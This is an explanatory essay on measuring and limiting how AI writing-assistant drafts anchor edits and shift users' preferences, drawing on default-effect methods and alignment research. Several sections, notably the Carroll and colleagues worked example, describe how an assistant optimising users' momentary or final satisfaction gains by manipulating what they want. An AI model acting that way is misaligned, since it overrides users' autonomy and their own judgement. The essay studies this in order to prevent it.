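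4. By the third assumption, the unaffected 75% prefer what they send. Of these users, 40 / 75, or about 53%, prefer the greeting.
5. The behaviour of the other 25% doesn't reveal what they prefer. If none of them want the greeting, 40% of all users want it. If all of them do, 65% want it.

The result is a range for the whole group, not a preference for each person. A user who removes the greeting doesn't want it, but a user who keeps it could belong to the 40% who would have added it or the 25% who follow the draft.

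Goldin and Reck applied the method to a health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. From these rates, they calculated that the default made no difference to 63.2% of employees, 77.7% of whom preferred to join. The other employees may have had different preferences, since the plan was less popular in groups that the default affected more. Goldin and Reck adjusted for this in two ways, and estimated that 75% or 69% of all employees wanted to join.

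With drafts, the unaffected users could be much less typical. In the earlier example, people rarely change formal drafts because the drafts look finished. Suppose 75% of a group want informal emails. The group turns 3.75% of the formal drafts informal and 10% of the informal drafts formal. Only 13.75% of users are unaffected by the draft, and 27% of them want informal emails, the same misleading figure that preference training produced. Goldin and Reck's range for the whole group is 3.75% to 90%. It includes the true figure of 75% but is too wide to be much use.

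Making drafts easier to change can narrow the range. Goldin and Reck call anything that makes people more or less likely to follow the frame, without changing what they want, a decision quality instrument. One example could be a button that adds or removes the greeting with one click, offered to a random half of users. Suppose, using numbers from another of Goldin and Reck's invented examples, that 50% of final emails by users with the button have the greeting when the draft did, and 45% when it didn't. The draft now makes no difference to 95% of users, and the share who want the greeting must be between 45% and 50%. The 20% of users who stopped following the draft had apparently followed it because changing it took effort or because they weren't paying attention. The calculation would fail if the button changed users' preferences, for example by making them think that greetings are old-fashioned.

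### When the draft changes what people want

The first assumption rules out preference shift. Goldin and Reck doubted that employees interpreted automatic enrolment as advice from their employer, partly because employees who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the default rate. A draft is much more like advice, because the assistant offers it as a good way to write the email.

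Suppose the 25% who follow the draft do so because whichever version they read convinces them. The final emails would be the same as before, but these users would have no single preference for the method to recover.

The range can also miss the prior preference. Suppose the rest of the draft is formal in both versions, and reading formal prose makes people feel an email needs a greeting. Before seeing either version, only 20% might have wanted one, well below the range of 40% to 65%. Randomizing the greeting reveals its effect but not the effect of the rest of the draft. Goldin and Reck similarly warn that their method can't remove a bias that affects people under both frames.

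### Four measures that fill the gap

The most direct measure of a prior preference is unaided text that people write before they see any drafts. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They made 150 judgements before the AI was involved. Then, on each trial, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could change it afterwards. They changed 32.72% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Comparing the answers before and after seeing the AI's on the same trial shows its immediate influence, while comparing them with the first 150 judgements can show whether people's own judgement has drifted. Similarly, an unaided email from the persuaded user would score 2 if written before the first draft, but about 3.5 if written just before the tenth.

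A second measure is to assign formal drafts to some users and casual drafts to others. Berzak and colleagues did something similar when they had students correct the same sentences from different starting points. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) shows how to analyse choices on an ordered scale, such as formality, by splitting it at each point in turn. Suppose 30% of emails score 5 or below for formality when the draft is formal, and 80% do when it is casual. Then between 30% and 80% of users want a 5 or below. The two drafts need to be on opposite sides of what a user wants. Someone who wants a 2 but keeps 90% of the gap between the draft and that score would turn drafts at 8 and 6 into emails at 7.4 and 5.6, and a researcher using this method would wrongly conclude that they want more than a 5.

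The third measure, a delayed unaided task, tests whether the draft's influence lasts. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with AI either allowed or forbidden. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without AI. In the first session, students with access to AI wrote essays with shorter sentences, simpler words and more text that a detector flagged as AI-generated. These differences faded in the second session, but the students who had had AI now scored higher on writing style and relevance to the question than those who had not. Later unaided text can therefore change because someone has become a better writer, even if their preferences haven't changed. These students used AI only once, and more of them asked it to explain concepts than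 to draft answers.

Finally, researchers can ask people to choose between versions some time later, without labels showing which version came from an AI draft. Röttger and colleagues' writers chose straight away, when they knew which paragraph was their own. After a delay, people find it harder to tell. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some of these steps. A week later, people often misremembered which ideas and sentences they had produced alone. When the idea had come from AI and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone. Edited drafts also mix the user's words with the AI's, so many users probably won't know which version is which. Some will still recognise their own phrases,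 and others will favour a version because they wrongly believe they wrote it. Researchers can check for both by asking people, after they choose, which version they think is theirs.

### Combining the measures

A single experiment could use all four measures:

1. Everyone writes several emails alone before seeing any drafts.
2. For a month, each person gets formal drafts at 8, casual drafts at 0, or no drafts, at random. Some drafts are for the same situations as the first emails. The drafts don't adapt to people's edits, so everyone in a group has similar exposure.
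3. Everyone writes alone again, a week after the last draft and a month after it.
4. Everyone chooses between unlabelled emails. People who had drafts compare their first unaided email with their edited email for the same situation. All participants also compare the same new pair, one formal and one casual.

The choices come last because reading the options could influence what people write. The group without drafts shows how much people's writing changes anyway. The four accounts predict different results:

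| Measure | Edits reveal what users already wanted | Drafts hold edits back | Users approve of the draft | Drafts change users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited emails compared with early unaided ones | Similar, if users can write what they want | Edited emails are much closer to the draft | Edited emails are closer to the draft | Edited emails are closer to the draft |
| Formal drafts compared with casual drafts | Both lead to about the same final formality | Final emails stay far apart | Final emails stay apart if both drafts are good | Final emails stay apart |
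| Later unaided emails | Same as before | Same as before | Same as before, or better if users have learned from the drafts | Closer to the kind of draft each user received |
| Own unaided email or own edited email | Little preference, if the two are similar | Unaided | Edited | Edited, while the new preference lasts |
| The same new pair for everyone | No difference between groups | No difference between groups | No difference between groups | Each group leans towards the style of its drafts |

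Opposed drafts test the first account more fairly than unaided text does. Someone who writes at 2 but has always wanted a 6 would edit both kinds of draft to about 6, which is far from their unaided email but is what they wanted. If the final emails stay far apart, having people choose between their own two versions helps to distinguish edits that stopped too early from edits they approved of. Approval and preference shift both predict that people will choose the edited version. The new pair can separate these two explanations, because a change in taste gives people a reason to favour the draft's style in other emails, whereas approval of a good draft does not.

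Real results would probably suggest both a shift in preference and edits that stopped too early. For example, the casual group might end up writing slightly more casually on their own, yet still prefer their unaided emails to the ones they edited. The design would then let researchers estimate the size of each effect.

### The two users again

If both users can write what they want, emails they write unaided before the first draft will score 2 for the persuaded user and 4 for the steady user. Unaided emails written after the drafts have settled will score 4 for both. The late emails alone can't distinguish the users, but comparing them with the early ones shows that only the persuaded user changed.

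Resetting the draft to 8 provides another test. Both users now want a 4, so the gap is 4 points. The persuaded user keeps 90% of it and the steady user keeps 85%:

persuaded user: 4 + 0.9 × (8 − 4) = 7.6

steady user: 4 + 0.85 × (8 − 4) = 7.4

Both users sent 7.4 the first time they got a draft at 8. When they get another draft at 8, the steady user makes the same edit, but the persuaded user makes a smaller one and sends 7.6. However, a steady user who had tired of editing and now kept 90% of the gap between their preference and the draft would also send 7.6, so the reset works best alongside text the users write without a draft.

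The difference of 0.2 is also small. If a user's emails typically vary by half a point for unrelated reasons, detecting the difference reliably would take about a hundred resets per user. Each reset would expose the user to another formal draft, which could shift their preference further.

A casual draft at the start would separate the users sooner. From a first draft at 0, the persuaded user would send 0.2 and the steady user 0.6. In the feedback model, the emails sent from drafts at 8 and 0 are enough to calculate both unknowns:

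share of the gap kept = (email from 8 − email from 0) / 8

preference = email from 0 / (1 − share of the gap kept)

For the persuaded user, these give (7.4 − 0.2) / 8 = 0.9 and 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. For the steady user, they give 0.85 and 4. But when people keep most of the draft, small errors can change the estimated preference a lot. If the persuaded user sent 0.3 instead of 0.2, their estimated preference would rise from 2 to about 2.7. The calculation also works only if people resist formal and casual drafts equally, and the first draft hasn't changed what they want before they see the second.

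### Costs and limits

Asking people to write first can change how they treat the draft. *PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI assistant for people who offer mental health support to their peers online. Participants who wrote a reply and then revised it with the assistant described the work as collaborative. When the system supplied the text, several felt more like proofreaders than authors. Someone who has just written their own email may therefore edit a draft more thoroughly than they would in everyday use. Writing first may also make them commit to an opinion, which Jakesch and colleagues wanted to avoid.

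Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting the unaided text weeks in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did with opinions. They can also have a random half of participants skip the first writing task, then check whether the two halves edit drafts differently. Using emails that people wrote before they had an assistant would avoid the problem, but those emails were written for other situations, and their writers' preferences may have since changed for unrelated reasons.

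Testing every combination of features in a long text is impractical, since twenty features that can each be present or absent produce more than a million possible drafts. Goldin and Reck suggest in an appendix comparing the two extremes, such as a draft with every formal feature and one with none. This requires each feature to influence people in the same direction regardless of the other features. That may not hold for writing, since a stiff greeting on a chatty email can look like a joke, and someone who would have typed that greeting themselves might delete it. The comparison also shows only which full set of features people prefer, so it can't show that someone wants a formal greeting and a casual second paragraph.

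Some users deliberately resist a draft, like the two writers in Bhat and colleagues' interviews who argued against the assistant. In the greeting example, a contrary user would remove the greeting when the draft has it and add it when the draft doesn't, and so would be counted in both the 35% who remove it and the 40% who add it. If the same 35% did both, only 5% of users would certainly want the greeting, and the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. To detect contrary users, researchers can check whether including the greeting in the draft makes it less common in the final emails of any group, such as an age group or occupation. Goldin and Reck found no such reversal in any group of employees, but a group could still have included a few contrary people.

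Strong anchoring also makes the estimates less precise, because few people go against the draft. With 500 users for each version of the draft, Goldin and Reck's formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for the estimate that 53% of unaffected users want the greeting. If only 15% of users were unaffected, the margin would be about 11 points. Estimating a single user's preference is harder still, because the researcher has to vary the drafts across many of that person's emails, and earlier drafts may affect later choices.

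The experiment would burden participants too. For a month, some of them would get drafts they don't want, and those who wrote unaided would lose the time the assistant normally saves them. If drafts change preferences, some participants would also leave the study wanting something different because of the group they happened to be in.

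## Which preferences to learn, and how to limit the draft's influence

Suppose an experiment has shown that the persuaded user wanted emails at a formality of 2 before the first draft and wants a 4 now. The developer still has to choose which preference the next draft should follow. More measurements won't help, because the developer already knows both.

### Four preferences an assistant could serve

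One option is to go back to drafting at 2. The assistant did not influence that preference, and a system that always aims for it gains little by persuading users to want something else. But the user may have moved to 4 for a good reason. If they learned from a draft that a difficult client replies faster to a proper greeting, drafts at 2 would follow a preference they no longer have, and they would have to add the greeting themselves every week.

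Drafting at a formality of 4 respects what the user wants now. They have to sign today's email, and many people would resent an assistant that overruled them in favour of what they wanted last year. But under this rule, influencing the user counts as success. If months of stiff drafts had pushed the user to 7, the assistant would keep writing at 7, just as it would for someone who had always liked formal emails.

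Users' later judgments have the benefit of hindsight. Sharma and colleagues found people who soon regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, so what they wanted when they pressed send was a poor guide. However, the assistant has also had more time to shape users' later preferences. A user might be glad of formal drafts after a year of receiving them, but might have been glad of casual drafts if the assistant had written those instead.

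The developer could also aim for the preferences the user would endorse on reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. This standard could accept a change such as the greeting that gets faster replies, but reject a stiff phrase that the user has merely got used to. However, nobody can observe these preferences, and someone has to decide what counts as good reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that this decision depends on preferences too, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. For example, someone who writes a condolence note in one go may not want the version they would reach after an hour's thought.

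Edits alone can't establish which preferences to learn either. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer from behaviour alone both how rational someone is and what they prefer. The observer has to add assumptions about what is good for the person.

### When the standard itself can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward from a fixed function, and moves to a new state. In the paper's version, the reward also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The same action can therefore be worth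 a different amount to the person after the change.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores being shown them at −100 before he believes in them and at 100 afterwards. No way of acting is best by both standards, a situation they call normative ambiguity.

The email user can face the same problem. In this invented example, the assistant can offer no draft, a casual draft or a formal draft, and the user's score for each depends on what they currently want.

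| What the user wants | No draft | Casual draft | Formal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual emails | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Formal emails | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The user starts out wanting casual emails. A formal draft makes them want formal emails next time, while a casual draft or no draft leaves their preference unchanged.

Over ten emails, casual drafts score 2 each, for a total of 20. The first formal draft loses 3 points, but the other nine score 4 each, for a total of 33. An assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's satisfaction at each moment will therefore change what the user wants. It will do so only if it plans at least four emails ahead, because three formal drafts total 5 and three casual ones total 6.

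Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize. The next table applies them to the ten emails.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Best drafts in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Formal | Favours making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to every email | Formal | Ignores what the user wanted earlier |
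| Initial reward | The user's at the start, applied to every email | Casual | Can lock in the starting preference |
| Natural shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the assistant | Casual | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the assistant must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Casual | May leave the assistant little it can do |
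| Myopic reward | The user's at each moment, with no planning ahead | Casual | Misses harm that appears later |
| Privileged reward | A preference that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose the preference |
| ParetoUD | Every preference the user could come to have | Casual, or a mixture | May allow only doing nothing |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to influence users. Even with a single email, the formal draft scores best, because the user judges it after it has changed what they want. Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human ratings similar, since people rate a response after reading it. Users also edit a draft after reading it, so training a system to minimize edits seems to carry the same risk.

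Initial reward looks safer, but the preferences it uses depend on when the person starts using the assistant. If another assistant had already made them want formal emails, this one would preserve that preference. Initial reward can also lead an assistant to move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant optimizing for that ambition would encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would always be unhappy as one.

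Myopic reward avoids the problem in the email example, but not in every case. Clickbait gets a website more clicks today but makes users trust the website less later, and a system that never plans ahead can't take that loss of trust into account.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Under every preference the user could come to have, the assistant's behaviour must score at least as well as having no assistant. Among the options that pass, the assistant must choose one that can't be improved under one preference without getting worse under another. Ten formal drafts fail because they score −30 for a user who wants casual emails. Ten casual drafts pass, scoring 20 for that user and 10 for one who wants formal emails. Six casual drafts and four formal ones also pass, with scores of 0 and 22, so the rule still permits some influence that the original user would dislike.

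The rule can also be too cautious. If each kind of draft scored 1 under the preference it matched and −3 under the other, no mixture would pass and the assistant could offer no drafts.

The scores alone can't show whether an influence is bad. If the user is working in a second language and wants to learn how lawyers write, the −3 followed by a run of 4s could describe lessons that were unpleasant at first and welcome later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to either accept a cautious system that may often do nothing or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

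### Penalties and limits on influence

A developer who can't say which changes in users' preferences are good can still treat large ones as suspect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They propose training a model on records of what users saw and chose, to learn how their preferences change. The developer then uses the model to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences, and compares the predicted changes with a baseline of changes considered safe.

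They used two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random, which they call natural preference shifts. During training, the recommender's score for each item the user picks has three equally weighted parts:

score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

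The next table shows the results for recommenders that planned ahead. Both could train on the simulated users directly.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Trained only on current preferences | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second recommender's engagement was about 30% lower when measured by current preferences, but it did much better by the other two standards. When the researchers trained both recommenders on the learned model of users instead, the second still had a higher total, at 15.52 compared with 3.36.

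All the users were simulated, in a setting chosen so that a recommender would benefit from shifting their preferences. The method also needs a rule that connects preferences to choices, which for drafts means predicting how much someone with a given preference would edit a given draft. Such a rule is hard to find because the persuaded user and the steady user have different preferences but make identical edits.

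Random drafts would also be a poor baseline for writing, since a random mixture of formal and casual emails could influence people too. People who write without drafts would be a better comparison. If those people's preferences stayed at 2, both baselines for the persuaded user would be 2. With a squared-distance penalty, the best draft for that user, who now wants a 4, would then be about 2.7, which matches neither their old preference nor their new one.

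Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit instead of a penalty. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to keep it within bounds. Their "bounded influence" rule measures the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline, then sets two limits:

gap at each step ≤ maximum gap

sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ influence budget

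For the persuaded user, whose baseline is 2, the gap is 0 at the first email, 0.3 at the second and 0.56 at the third, and it keeps rising toward 2. The assistant would break the first limit at the sixth email if the maximum gap were 1, and the second limit at the eleventh if the budget were 10.

Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to restrict how fast preferences change, but as written it restricts how far they can move from the baseline, however slowly they move. Under the second limit, users keep using up the budget after their preferences stop changing. A user who settled happily at 4 would use up nearly two more points with every email, so any fixed budget would eventually run out.

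No experiment supports the proposal, and it leaves others to choose the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline. For the baseline, Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. The choice matters for writing because someone who asks for help learning business English should expect to change more than someone who only wants to reschedule a meeting.

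### Letting users decide how they change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to penalties based on a baseline because some people want their preferences to change. They give the example of a person who dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them, having missed out on a lot of good food. A system that kept this person away from mushrooms would protect a preference the person wants to change.

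A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Franklin and colleagues add that people care how their preferences change, and call these concerns preference-change preferences. One user might be glad to become more formal by any means. Another might accept being persuaded by an explanation of what clients expect, but object to picking up the habit from hundreds of drafts.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for consent before making it. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred so that they can correct them. For example, someone who has watched several 1970s musicals could say that these were an exception.

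This approach suits a writing assistant fairly well, because the developer can ask users before the first draft. A user could say that they want to keep their own style or learn a more formal one. Asking later is less informative, because the persuaded user would sincerely agree if the assistant told them that they seem to like emails at 4.

Consent also requires an accurate forecast of the draft's influence, and nobody yet knows how much drafts change people's taste in writing. Informing people may not protect them either, since warnings about a biased assistant did not stop it from shifting opinions. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could manipulate meta-preferences too, although they expect these to be more stable. For example, a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

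Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A user who vaguely wishes they were more formal but hates every formal draft should probably get casual ones.

### Measures that researchers have tested

Developers can reduce a draft's influence without first deciding whose preference should count. One way is to have users write the text and let the AI comment on it. Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) compared a system of this kind, *AnchoredAI*, with a chat window. The name refers to attaching each AI comment to the passage it discusses, not to the influence of a starting value.

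In the study, 22 students revised other people's essays, using each interface for one task on grammar and style and another on structure and argument.

| | Chat | Comments attached to passages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay changed, grammar and style | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Words per paste, grammar and style | 199 | 35 |
| Share of the essay changed, structure and argument | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
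| Words per paste, structure and argument | 186 | 69 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 52 | 81 |
| Effort (0–100) | 41 | 73 |

With attached comments, the students felt more in control and more like the main contributor. One student said they had just copied the whole revised essay from the chat, but had to think about each change when the suggestions came a little at a time. Reported effort rose by about three quarters, and Lou and colleagues describe the extra work as a "desirable difficulty".

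The students hadn't written the essays, so the experiment can't show whether comments help people produce the text they want. There is still good reason to expect that they do, because when people start from their own text, any tendency to stay near the starting point keeps them close to their own writing instead of the AI's.

Asking users for their own points first has a similar purpose. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas before using a language model had ideas less similar to the model's and felt more autonomy and ownership. But writing something first doesn't make people edit a draft thoroughly. The writers in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* had already written their own paragraphs, yet they left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited, whichever model wrote them.

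An assistant can also ask questions instead of supplying text. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write about what they were grateful for, either as a letter or as a private reflection. Half of the assistants offered wording after a one-second pause, while the others asked a question after 20 seconds. When people divided ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those who got questions gave themselves a larger share. Answers to a separate set of questions about ownership showed no reliable difference.

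People rated the assistant that asked questions as less usable, and some overlooked its questions. The exercise was meant to make people feel better, but the balance of their positive over negative feelings improved only with the assistant that suggested wording. The two assistants differed in both timing and the kind of help they gave, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Giving people less text at a time may limit the draft's influence, but the evidence is mixed. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, a full AI answer showed up more in people's writing than an outline did. But the full answers were for an analytical task and the outlines for a creative one, so the tasks could explain the difference. The same researchers built an editor that shows writers how similar their text is to the AI's as they type. It seemed to make people more aware of what they were reusing, but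 only four people tried it.

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) let their assistant help with only one sentence at a time, and only on request. Their 176 participants still felt less ownership of assisted texts than of an email they wrote alone, by 0.85 to 1.03 points on a 7-point scale. Participants also found the assisted tasks about 0.9 points less demanding. Each kind of help was used for a different kind of document, which may explain part of both differences.

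A random half of the participants also gave the assistant a sample of their earlier writing, so that it could imitate their style. This restored 0.43 points of ownership and did not make the tasks more demanding. It also raised the share of AI text in the final documents by five percentage points. People may have accepted more AI text because the sentences suited them better, or because familiar wording made them less critical.

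Such a sample is also useful to a preference learner because it can predate the assistant's drafts. In the feedback model, with the persuaded user's figures, the lasting shift in preference is a third of the initial gap between draft and preference. If a sample allowed the assistant to start at 3 instead of 8, the user's preference would shift by a third of a point instead of two points. The sample has to suit the task, though, since how someone writes to friends shows little about how they want to address a client.

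Writers don't necessarily prefer AI text that matches them more closely. In Röttger and colleagues' study, reranking made the AI's paragraphs less exaggerated, but writers then preferred them less often.

### Proposals that still need testing

An assistant could offer two drafts, one formal and one casual. If the original user, who wants a 2, saw drafts at 8 and 0, they would probably start from the casual one and send a 0.2. That is 1.8 points from what they want, compared with 5.4 for the email at 7.4. A preference learner could also infer from the choice that the user leans towards casual emails, which it couldn't infer from edits to a formal draft alone.

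The evidence for giving users two drafts to choose from is indirect. Writers interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) wanted to choose between suggestions, have the final say and be able to switch the AI off. This doesn't show that a choice would bring the final text closer to what people want. Users would also have to read twice as much, and both drafts could share a pattern that neither the user nor the developer notices. Alternating formal and casual drafts at random would spare users the extra reading, but would sometimes give them a draft they dislike.

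Developers could also change the training. Because users may keep text without having chosen it, a model could learn less from unchanged words than from words the user added. The difficulty is deciding how much less. In the earlier example of a stock greeting, 80 users kept it and 20 replaced it. If each kept greeting has weight w, a model that imitates the emails will use the greeting at this rate:

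80w / (80w + 20)

Even with half weight, the rate is 67%. To match the 10% of users who would have written the greeting themselves, w has to be 1/36, and the developer can calculate that only by knowing how often people write the greeting unaided. With zero weight, the model would never use it. Too low a weight would also discard real approval, since writers in Röttger and colleagues' study liked most of the paragraphs they left unedited at least as much as their own.

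To find the missing figure, the assistant could withhold its draft from a random tenth of emails and learn from what people write without it. Users would spend more time on those emails. If drafts saved as much work on emails as they did in Liu and colleagues' translation study, withholding one in ten would increase the total work of writing emails by about 7%.

Earlier drafts may still influence the text from these tasks. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* found such an influence on some people's ideas, and recommends that designers check how people perform without AI after they have used it. The earliest draft-free emails are therefore the best record of a prior preference. If the persuaded user's draft-free emails moved from 2 towards 4 over several months, the assistant could show them an early email beside a recent one and ask whether they welcome the change.
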